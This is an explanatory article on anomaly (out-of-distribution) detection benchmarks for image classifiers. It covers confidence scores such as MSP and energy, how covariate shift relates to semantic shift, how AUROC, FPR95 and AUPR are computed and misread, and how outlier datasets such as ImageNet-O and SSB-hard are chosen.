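# Anomaly detection benchmarks for image classifiers and how they are combined with robustness evaluation

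## What an anomaly detection test asks of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers train it on pictures that people have labelled, then measure its accuracy on more pictures of the same kind. In use, it also receives pictures that fit none of the labels, and pictures that fit a label but look unlike the training data because of blur, bad light or an unusual style. Two kinds of benchmark (shared test sets with an agreed way of scoring) cover these cases. Anomaly detection benchmarks measure whether a score can flag a picture that shows none of the known classes. Robustness benchmarks measure how often the classifier still gets the label right when a picture's appearance has changed. The two kinds developed largely separately, and anyone who combines them has to decide how to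 treat a blurred picture of a known object, because robustness benchmarks require the classifier to recognise it and some anomaly detection papers count it as an anomaly to reject.

### From picture to label

Take a classifier of dog breeds. The picture passes through the layers of the network, and the second-to-last layer produces a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features (a single one of these numbers is an activation). The last layer combines the features into one number per breed, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

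$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The breed probabilities add up to one, and the classifier returns the most probable breed. The list has no "none of these" option, so the classifier labels even a photograph of a car as a breed of dog, such as a whippet.

When a breed classifier is shown a car, the probabilities it assigns to the breeds are often uneven. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so with three breeds, the logits 9, 5, 5 and the logits 2, −2, −2 both give the top breed about 96%, even though its logit is much higher in the first case. Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead turns into near certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

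### A score and a threshold

A detector sits on top of the classifier. It consists of a confidence score $S(x)$, computed for each image $x$, and a threshold $\lambda$: the system accepts the image if $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. An accepted image keeps the label that the classifier gave it. (Some papers flip the sign, so that a high score means "foreign".)

The oldest and simplest score in this literature is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p_k$, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used. A detector only needs normal images to score higher than anomalies, so MSP can be useful even though it is a poor estimate of how likely the label is to be right, as the 91% on pure noise shows. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with photographs of scenes as anomalies. The scenes got an average top probability of 72%, but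 a random CIFAR-10 image still outscored a random scene 95% of the time (this is the AUROC, where 50% is chance). With a classifier for handwritten digits and printed letters as anomalies, the AUROC was only 85%, and the letters got an average top probability of 92%.

MSP can score a familiar image as anomalous when the classifier divides its probability among similar classes. If a clean photograph shows a husky and the classifier splits its probability between Siberian husky and malamute, the score drops to about 0.5 and the detector may reject the picture, even though the dog's breed is on the list. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, traced poor results on large label sets to this splitting and proposed using the largest logit instead. The change made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (an average AUROC of 90.2% against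 90.1%). For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8%, but more than half of that gain came from one set of computer-generated blobs. On photographs of unfamiliar kinds of scene, the AUROC rose from 61% to 64%.

The energy score takes in all the logits at once. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the negative energy, which in its plainest form is $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The connection with MSP is short enough to write down:

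$$\log \max_k p_k = z_{\max} - \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j}$$

Both terms on the right tend to be high for known classes, and MSP subtracts one from the other, so it loses much of the signal. In their example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number have softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. This is a single pair, presumably chosen to make the point. Across six sets of anomalies, replacing MSP with energy reduced the average share of anomalies accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known images (FPR95) from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. Researchers are still modifying the score. *TriScore* (2026) first subtracts each class's average logit, because some classes get high logits regardless of the image.

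Other families of detector go further back into the network, or use a different kind of network altogether:

- Activation-reshaping methods edit the features, recompute the logits and then apply a score such as energy. *ReAct* (2021) clips activations above a limit, and *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) removes most of them and lightly adjusts the rest.
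- Distance methods compare the features with those of the training images. The score in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) comes from the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image; earlier work fitted Gaussian distributions to the features.
- Vision-language methods use a model such as CLIP, which places pictures and text in a common space. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022) measures how similar the picture is to the text for each class name, passes the similarities through a softmax and takes the largest. The "known classes" are then simply the names that somebody supplies.

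Most of these detectors work on a classifier that has already been trained. Other methods change the training, for instance by showing the network a collection of outliers and pushing its class probabilities for them towards uniform.

### The blurred dog, the painted dog and the wolf

A dog-breed classifier might be given a clean photograph of a beagle, a blurred copy of that photograph, a painting of a beagle, a photograph of a wolf and a photograph of a car. The clean beagle photograph is an in-distribution (ID) image. The blurred copy and the painting show covariate shift, which means they look different from the clean photograph but "beagle" is still the right label. The wolf and the car show semantic shift, because none of the classifier's breed labels is right for them. These two are the anomalies, or novel-class images, which most papers call out-of-distribution (OOD). The wolf is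 a near outlier and the car a far one, at least by content.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images $P(x)$ while the labelling rule $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. It defines semantic shift as a change to test labels that don't overlap with the training labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines semantic shift more symmetrically, as a change in $P(y \mid x)$ with $P(x)$ held fixed. That condition is hard to satisfy with real pictures, because photographs of wolves don't look like a random sample of photographs of beagles and pugs. Images of new classes nearly always look different from the training images, so a test that appears to measure detection of semantic shift may partly measure detection of covariate shift.

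Whether an image shows a new class or an unfamiliar example of a known class depends on the classifier's list of labels. A dog breed missing from the training data is a new class for a breed classifier, but only an unfamiliar-looking dog for a classifier that separates dogs from cats. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with apes and bears, in which new breeds of ape are still apes, but a meerkat or a house number is neither an ape nor a bear. Sometimes the list of labels isn't enough to decide. If the only training classes are "dog" and "vehicle", the network may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and *ImageNet-OOD* points out that a cat could then reasonably count as either a new class or an odd-looking animal.

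### ImageNet-C

The standard source of corrupted pictures is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes (over a hundred of them dog breeds). They applied 15 types of corruption by algorithm:

| Group | Corruption types |
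|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. Most types imitate problems that real cameras have. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, and frost when ice forms on the lens. Where possible, the effect also varies between images, so each picture has different fog, for example. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage.

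Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure a classifier's average performance on ordinary image corruptions. Adversarial robustness, a separate subject, concerns the worst small change an attacker could tailor to a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and supplied one extra type per group for further experiments, which is why some papers count 19. The benchmark also has a CIFAR-10 version.

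Each corrupted image keeps the label of the clean original, but at the highest severity that label becomes doubtful. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to test ways of steering image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. If noise completely hides a beagle, the official label is still "beagle", but a system that declines to give it should hardly be marked wrong.

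### What the evaluator wants to know

There are at least three reasons to run such tests, and they call for different behaviour on the same pictures. An evaluator may want to find new classes, for example to collect data for the next version of the classifier. The detector should then flag a wolf, which belongs to a new class, but not a blurred beagle, which belongs to a known one. An evaluator who cares about accuracy under corruption tests only known classes and usually has no detector. An evaluator who wants to avoid wrong answers cares about any wrong label, whatever the cause.

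| Picture and label returned | Finding new classes | Staying accurate under corruption | Avoiding wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean beagle, "beagle" | accept | correct | accept |
| Clean beagle, "basset" | accept | error | reject |
| Blurred beagle, "beagle" | accept | correct | accept |
| Blurred beagle, "basset" | accept | error | reject |
| Wolf or car, any breed | reject | outside the test | reject |

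When a classifier labels a beagle as a basset, a detector built to find new classes earns credit for accepting the image, because beagle is a known class. Jaeger and colleagues object that many papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection promise in their introductions to catch the classifier's mistakes, but then score how well the detector identifies images labelled as outliers, whether or not the classifier was wrong. Jaeger and colleagues treat robustness and rejection as two parts of one job, which is to prevent as many wrong answers as possible and then catch the ones that remain (failure detection). This seems right for someone deploying a classifier, but searching for new classes is still useful to someone who wants to add wolves to the label list and has no use for mislabelled beagles.

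The table also assumes that a blurred beagle belongs with the known classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts such pictures as ID in its full-spectrum test, because a classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. Recent papers differ on this. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) runs a full-spectrum test, while *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes the corrupted images of ImageNet-C in what its detector should flag. Giving corrupted images low scores therefore worsens a detector's results in the first paper and improves them in the second.

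A test can reasonably require a detector either to accept or to reject images that differ from the training data, but it is a problem when a paper doesn't state which images should pass. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruption to damage that leaves the task without a sensible answer, and says the field has no universal boundary between them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that in medical imaging one may well want the system to reject anything that departs from the training data.

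### Competing names for the task

*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some papers use "anomaly", "outlier", "novelty" and "out-of-distribution" interchangeably, while others don't. It tries to distinguish the terms using horses as an example, with a zebra as an anomaly, an improbable horse as an outlier, and a new breed of horse as a novelty. Few papers on classifiers follow these distinctions, and in their benchmarks an "outlier dataset" generally means a set of images from unknown classes.

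"OOD detection" is the usual name for the task when the model is a classifier with several classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term. "Open-set recognition" is, for most purposes, the same task of classifying the known classes and rejecting the rest. The survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues attributes the difference mainly to how benchmarks are usually built. Open-set recognition benchmarks split one dataset by class, for example by training on six of the ten digits and treating the other four as unknown. In OOD detection, the whole dataset is known and the anomalies come from other datasets. Open-set recognition researchers also discourage training on extra outliers.

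Wang and colleagues propose that open-set recognition concerns semantic shift and OOD detection concerns covariate shift, whereas the survey holds that both concern new classes. Their proposal is understandable, because anomalies taken from another dataset differ in cameras, cropping and backgrounds as well as in class. When Wang and colleagues ran detectors from both fields on both kinds of benchmark, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

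"Anomaly detection" is the broadest term. Papers on classifiers use it for the task described here, but the older sense doesn't require a classifier. The familiar example is factory inspection, where the best-known benchmark is MVTec-AD. A system learns from pictures of defect-free products and has to flag defective ones. It treats everything normal as a single group, so there is no classification accuracy to preserve and there are no wrong labels to detect. A scratch on a part is a covariate shift, because the object is still the same kind of thing, but the system must still flag it as a defect.

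## Computing the metrics and reading them correctly

Papers that test anomaly detection on image classifiers nearly all follow the same procedure. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues carry it out like this:

1. Train a classifier on the known classes, or load a finished one. For CIFAR-10 they train a small network three times, and for ImageNet they download one.
2. Compute a confidence score for every ID test image (9,000 for CIFAR-10, 45,000 for ImageNet). The classifier's accuracy comes from the same images.
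3. Compute the same score for every image in an outlier dataset, such as photographs of house numbers.
4. Compare the two lists of scores. This gives an AUROC, an AUPR and an FPR95 for that dataset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other outlier datasets and average the results, with near and far outliers kept apart.

If the detector has adjustable settings, the evaluator fixes them beforehand on separate images.

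Step 4 uses only two lists of numbers, so a small example is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose five ID images score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and four anomalies score 0.92, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40.

### AUROC

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one ID image and one anomaly, in which the ID image has the higher score. With ID scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and anomaly scores $t_1, \dots, t_m$,

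$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big( \mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j] \Big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts half. The example has 20 pairs. Two ID images outscore the anomaly at 0.92, four outscore the one at 0.70, and all five outscore each of the other two. That makes 16 correctly ordered pairs, and an AUROC of 80%.

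The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve shows what happens as the threshold moves. Lowering the threshold through the example gives these points:

| Accept scores of at least | ID images accepted | Anomalies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.92 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.70 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.60 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
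| 0.40 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 4 |

AUROC is also the area under the stepped curve that plots the share of ID images accepted (vertical axis) against the share of anomalies accepted (horizontal axis), which is again 80%. The pair-counting version is easier to remember, but the curve makes it clearer that AUROC is an average over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would choose.

### FPR95 and the choice of positive class

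FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The true positive rate is the share of positives that the detector identifies as positive, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it identifies as positive. Under these definitions, either the ID images or the anomalies can be the positives.

If ID images are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of anomalies accepted at the highest threshold that still accepts at least 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, the threshold must accept all five. It is therefore 0.60, which also accepts the anomalies scoring 0.92 and 0.70, so FPR95 is 2 of 4, or 50%.

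If anomalies are the positive class, the detector must catch at least 95% of them, which here means all four. The threshold must therefore be just above 0.92, so the detector also rejects the ID images that scored 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. This makes FPR95 3 of 5, or 60%. AUROC is 80% whichever class is positive, because swapping the two classes and reversing the scores leaves the same pairs correctly ordered.

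The choice of FPR95 definition can change which detector looks better. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, made up score distributions for nine imaginary detectors, three of which had the same AUROC of 84.7%. One of the three accepted 46% of anomalies when it kept 95% of the ID images, and rejected 61% of ID images when it caught 95% of the anomalies. Another accepted 80% of anomalies and rejected 46% of ID images under the same two conditions. The first detector therefore looks better when FPR95 is measured with 95% of ID images kept, and the second when it is measured with 95% of anomalies caught.

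Published papers use both definitions. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counted ID images as positive, but version 1.5 counts anomalies as positive. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as precedent for counting anomalies as positive, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list Hendrycks and Gimpel among the papers that count ID images as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found papers that never state which class is positive. Software libraries differ too. The pytorch-ood library labels anomalies as positive before computing its metrics (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), while the detectors library labels ID images as positive. A table that copies FPR95 values from several papers may therefore mix two different quantities under one heading.

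For most purposes, the version with ID images as positive seems more useful. Someone deploying a classifier has plenty of images of the known classes and can find the threshold that accepts 95% of them. That threshold stays the same whatever anomalies turn up later. With anomalies as positive, each outlier dataset gets its own threshold, which the user could find only by knowing the anomalies in advance. That threshold also depends on the few highest-scoring anomalies, and any known-class images accidentally included in the outlier dataset will tend to be among them. This version is still useful when missing an anomaly would be very harmful, because it measures how many known-class images the system would have to reject to catch nearly all anomalies.

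### Precision, AUPR and the share of anomalies

AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on how many anomalies there are relative to ID images, apart from random error. Precision does. With anomalies as the positive class, precision is the share of rejected images that really are anomalies. If a detector catches a share $c$ of anomalies, falsely rejects a share $f$ of ID images, and receives $k$ ID images for every anomaly, then

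$$\text{precision} = \frac{c}{c + k f}$$

A detector that catches 80% of anomalies and wrongly rejects 10% of ID images has a precision of 89% when there is one anomaly per ID image, 62% at one per five, and 7% at one per 99. In the last case, 1,000 images contain 10 anomalies. The detector catches 8 of them but also rejects 99 of the 990 ID images, so somebody who checks the rejected images by hand will look at 107 to find 8 anomalies. At this ratio, even a detector that caught every anomaly while rejecting only 5% of ID images, and so had an FPR95 of zero, would have a precision of 17%.

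AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. If $P_k$ and $R_k$ are precision and recall at the $k$-th threshold, in the order in which recall rises from $R_0 = 0$, a common way to compute the area is

$$\text{AUPR} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\, P_k$$

Papers write AUPR-out when anomalies are positive and AUPR-in when ID images are. For AUPR-out in the example, go through the images from the lowest score upwards. The four anomalies come in places 1, 2, 4 and 7, so precision as the detector reaches each of them is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7, and the average is 83%. AUPR-in, from the highest score downwards, is 85%. (Some programs, detectors among them, join the points of the curve with straight lines instead. That would make AUPR-out 81% here, though the difference shrinks when there are thousands of images.)

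If each ID image appears ten times, the test has 50 ID images and still four anomalies. The detector hasn't changed and AUROC is still 80%, but AUPR-out falls to 59% and AUPR-in rises to 98%. Random scores would give an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test, which is 7% for AUPR-out and 93% for AUPR-in, so the AUPR-in of 98% is only five points above chance.

In benchmarks, the ratio of ID images to anomalies usually follows from the size of the outlier dataset. Zhang and colleagues pair 45,000 ImageNet test images with two outlier datasets in turn, SSB-hard with 49,000 anomalies and NINCO with 5,879. Random scores would get an AUPR-out of about 52% on SSB-hard and 12% on NINCO, so the two results can't sensibly be compared, and their average means very little. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) has an even larger imbalance, with 48,365 ID images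 and 655 anomalies, or about 74 to one.

None of these ratios is an estimate of how often anomalies occur in use. If a paper gives the share of anomalies caught and the share of ID images falsely rejected, both at a stated threshold, readers can use the formula above to work out precision for their own ratio. They can't do this from AUPR alone. Detection accuracy, which some papers also report, has the same weakness as AUPR. Worse, it can be high for a detector that catches no anomalies. With one anomaly per 99 ID images, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues add that some papers give the accuracy at whichever threshold works best, and others at a fixed true positive rate.

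### Setting a threshold

Deploying a detector requires choosing a single threshold, and AUROC gives little help with that choice. An AUROC of 100% guarantees that some threshold perfectly separates the test anomalies from the ID images, but it doesn't show what that threshold is, and the right one for house numbers may be wrong for landscapes.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 classifier with ODIN, a detector that softens the softmax and slightly alters each image before taking the largest probability. They tried two thresholds, each applied to all outlier datasets. The first was set to reject 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The second was set using CIFAR-100 as a separate set of anomalies, at the point where the detector wrongly rejects CIFAR-10 images and wrongly accepts CIFAR-100 images at the same rate. This second threshold rejects about 20% of the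 CIFAR-10 images.

| Outlier dataset | AUROC | Anomalies accepted, first threshold | Anomalies accepted, second threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |

The detector misses half of the house numbers at the first threshold, even though its average AUROC is 95.6%. The AUROC for house numbers is still 90% because it also covers thresholds at which the detector rejects a large part of the known images and catches most house numbers. The stricter threshold reduces the share of missed house numbers to 17%, but the detector then rejects a fifth of the known images.

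Two outlier datasets can also have almost the same AUROC but differ greatly at the threshold that matters. Rozumnyi and colleagues built theirs from ImageNet validation images that are labeled as a known class but show something else. They paired a strong classifier with 21 detectors and reported the best result for each metric. By AUROC, their dataset looked slightly easier than IN1k-OOD, the hardest of the existing datasets they tried (84.2% against 83.3%). But FPR95, with ID images as positive, was 65% on their dataset and 48% on IN1k-OOD.

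Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose an extra metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the share of ID images rejected and the share of anomalies accepted against the threshold, then average the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and a wide gap between the two groups of scores lowers the AUTC. Two of their hypothetical detectors both have an AUROC of 100%, but one has a wide gap and an AUTC of 5%, while the other has a very narrow gap and an AUTC of 43%. Most people would rather deploy the first, because a small mistake in setting its threshold causes no errors.

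However, the width of a gap depends on the units of the score. Taking the square root of every score and of the threshold changes the AUTC but no decisions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and their experiment suggests that it matters. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has a worse AUTC than the detector SNGP (34% against 26%), although ODIN accepts 4% of the anomalies and SNGP 14% when each rejects 5% of ID images. Error rates at a fixed threshold are more informative for choosing between the two. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting such rates beside any summary metric, using one threshold for all outlier datasets and setting it without the test anomalies.

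### Averaging over outlier datasets

Most papers summarise a detector by its average score over several outlier datasets. Each dataset usually counts equally, so the average depends on how many easy and hard ones the evaluator included. Many detectors have improved mainly on the easy ones.

Averaging AUROC over all the outlier datasets can mislead, as the ImageNet results of Zhang and colleagues show. They test on two near-outlier datasets and three far ones. The nearest-neighbour detector has an AUROC of 71.1% on near outliers and 90.2% on far ones, while MSP has 76.0% and 85.2%. Averaged over all five datasets, the nearest-neighbour detector would lead by 82.5% to 81.5%, even though it is five points worse on near outliers, which are harder to recognise. With two far datasets instead of three, and the same group averages, the two detectors would be level at 80.6%. Zhang and colleagues avoid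 this problem by reporting the near and far averages separately, though a group average can still hide a single dataset on which the detector fails.

FPR95 varies even more between datasets. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best FPR95 for their strongest classifier was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 17% on NINCO and 65% on their own images. These figures are optimistic because each comes from whichever of the 21 detectors did best on that dataset, and no single detector achieves all three. Their average is 28%, which is far from the result on any of the datasets.

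We also learn little from datasets that every detector has nearly solved. Yang and colleagues noted in 2022 that scores on some benchmarks already exceeded 99%, and that researchers saw little value in going from 99.2% to 99.4%. Such a dataset is still useful for checking that nothing has broken, but including it in an average mostly shrinks the differences between detectors.

### Variation between training runs and between samples

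Two classifiers with the same design and training images still differ somewhat, because training starts from random numbers and goes through the images in random order. The first OpenOOD reported results from a single training run. Zhang and colleagues use three runs (except on ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class version) and report the standard deviation, which is often a few tenths of a point of AUROC but can be far larger. On CIFAR-10 with far outliers, it is 0.4 points for MSP, 0.9 for energy and 15.5 for OpenGAN, which trains a second network to tell known from unknown features.

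Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean of three runs extends about two and a half standard deviations to each side. Energy's average of 91.2% on those far outliers therefore has a margin of more than two points, and MSP is only half a point behind. However, both scores work on an already trained classifier, so an evaluator can compute them on the same three networks and compare them on each one. If energy beats MSP by half a point every time, that is better evidence than two averages with overlapping margins. Tables that give only a mean and a standard deviation for each detector omit these per-network differences.

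The training recipe often matters more than the random initialization. Zhang and colleagues compared ImageNet classifiers of the same design trained with different data augmentation methods. When the recipe included AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each image, the AUROC of one activation-reshaping detector on near outliers rose from 78.2% to 82.2%. MSP gained only 1.5 points, so the gap between the two detectors more than doubled. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examine such effects on a larger scale in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, with 21 detectors and 56 ResNet-50 classifiers. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) likewise argue in *Why Out-of-Distribution detection experiments are not reliable* that subtle experimental details make the rankings unreliable. A detector that ranks first on one downloaded classifier may simply suit that classifier's training recipe.

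Small outlier datasets add sampling error. With ID images as positive and the threshold fixed, FPR95 is just the proportion of $n$ anomalies that the detector accepts. If the true proportion is $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate a standard error of at most 1.95 points for their 655 images, which gives a 95% margin of error of under 3.9 points either way. This margin is small enough to establish that their dataset is harder than the others, but too large to rank the two best classifiers on it, which score 64.4% and 65.0%. A dataset of 100 images would have a margin of up to about 10 points.

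There also need to be many ID images, because they determine the threshold. With 48,365 images, the error is negligible. But a hospital that sets its threshold on 200 scans, aiming to reject 5% of normal ones, could easily end up rejecting 2% or 8%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of the other outlier datasets. FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 1.8 points across subsets of the same dataset, while the spread between datasets was 13 to 16 points. Adding images from the same source would reduce only the variation within a dataset. An evaluator therefore learns more about how a detector handles unfamiliar anomalies by adding a different kind of outlier dataset than by enlarging one that already has several thousand images.

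## Choosing the outlier datasets

Anything missing from the classifier's label list can serve as an anomaly, including random static, a photograph of a brick wall or an unlisted breed of dog. Researchers have mostly used whatever images were easily available. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 papers and found no consistent pairing of outliers with known classes. This inconsistency makes results hard to compare, because a detector that ranks first on one outlier dataset can rank near the bottom on another.

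### Noise, blobs and borrowed datasets

The easiest anomalies to produce are randomly generated images, such as Gaussian noise or coloured blobs. An evaluator can make any number of them and be sure that none shows a known class. They are useful for checking that a detector works at all, but a detector can pass this test without responding to objects. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) points out that local image statistics alone are enough to recognise some commonly used anomalies.

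Reusing a whole dataset collected for another task also takes little effort. Common choices are SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits), Textures (surfaces and patterns), LSUN, SUN and Places (all three scenes), and iNaturalist (plants, in the version used for ImageNet). Their labels overlap little with most lists of object classes, so they need less sorting, and many older papers report results on them. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, object that SUN, Textures and iNaturalist each come from a very specific domain and lack the variety of real-world images. These datasets also introduce covariate shift.

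With such narrow datasets, a detector can look good or bad by accident. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists results for each dataset, using a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. The Mahalanobis detector, which fits Gaussian distributions to the features, has an AUROC of 89.8% on Textures and 63.7% on iNaturalist. MSP has 82.4% on Textures and 88.4% on iNaturalist. The Mahalanobis detector is therefore about 7 points better on Textures but about 25 points worse on iNaturalist, so an evaluator who tested on only one of them would prefer a different detector depending on which they used.

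### Classes close to the known ones

To keep the source of the images constant, an evaluator can split one dataset by class, as open-set recognition benchmarks do. Zhang and colleagues consider the usual splits, such as six classes of CIFAR-10 against the other four, too small to represent real use. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImageNet-X, which splits ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 known and 500 unknown. It divides the classes under each parent in WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet takes its labels, so that closely related classes end up on opposite sides. For example, the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees is unknown.

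The drawback is that an ordinary downloaded ImageNet classifier has already learned all 1,000 classes, so the evaluator must train a new one on the known half. Noda and colleagues avoid this by testing detectors based on CLIP, for which the known classes are just a list of names. (CLIP has very probably seen pictures of the Great Pyrenees too.)

The other way to get closely related anomalies is to use the ImageNet-21K classes that are not in ImageNet-1K, its 1,000-class subset. The same people collected both sets of classes in the same way, and the evaluator can test any downloaded ImageNet-1K classifier. SSB-hard uses 980 of these additional classes.

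Some of the extra classes overlap with the known ones, though. "Bear" is a separate class in ImageNet-21K, but its pictures may show brown bears, which are a known class. But removing every doubtful class limits what the benchmark can test. Yang and colleagues left out everything that WordNet lists under "organism", so ImageNet-OOD can't show whether a detector would catch a wolf.

Many current classifiers have also trained on ImageNet-21K before specialising in the 1,000 classes, and for them the "unknown" classes aren't new. Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that this matters. They compared EVA02-L, which trained on ImageNet-21K labels, with DINOv3, which learned its features without labels and then received a classification layer for the 1,000 classes. The figures are FPR95 with ID images as positive, from the best of 21 detectors in each case:

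| Outlier dataset | Source | EVA02-L | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | outside ImageNet | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 18.8% | 38.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 33.1% | 51.4% |

The two networks perform about the same on NINCO, but DINOv3 does much worse on the datasets from ImageNet-21K. The networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The mislabelled validation images from Rozumnyi and colleagues are also close to the known classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that was originally labelled "electric ray". Such images are hard because people confused them with a known class. The supply is limited, since only 655 of the 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had left without a class passed the group's checks.

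### Images that fooled one classifier

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues wanted anomalies that a classifier couldn't recognise from simple cues. To build ImageNet-O, they removed the 1,000 known classes from the full ImageNet collection and kept the images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a known class with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 clear pictures by hand. A typical example is a Tyrannosaurus rex, which resembles the known class triceratops.

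They report that these images also fool other networks. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select them, performs near chance on them. So the images are hard in general, but harder for the ResNet-50 used to select them than for an equally good classifier.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose classifiers A and B are equally good, and each separates ordinary anomalies from ID images with an AUROC of 92%. Their scores on anomalies agree only partly, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5. We now keep the 6% of anomalies that get the highest scores from A. If the scores are normally distributed and we measure them in standard deviations above the average anomaly, then

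$$\mathbb{E}[S_B \mid \text{selected}] = \rho \; \mathbb{E}[S_A \mid \text{selected}]$$

The selected images' scores average about 2 standard deviations above the mean for A but only 1 for B. If the ID scores have the same spread, A's AUROC on these images falls to about 50% and B's to about 77%. Some of the images scored high on A because of accidents in A's training that B doesn't share.

In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O. ResNet-50 came last, behind even the MobileNets, which are small networks designed for phones. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, ImageNet-O is the second hardest of 11 outlier datasets for ResNet-50 but the fifth easiest for EVA02-L. An evaluator who relied on ImageNet-O would therefore overestimate how much newer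 networks improve on ResNet-50.

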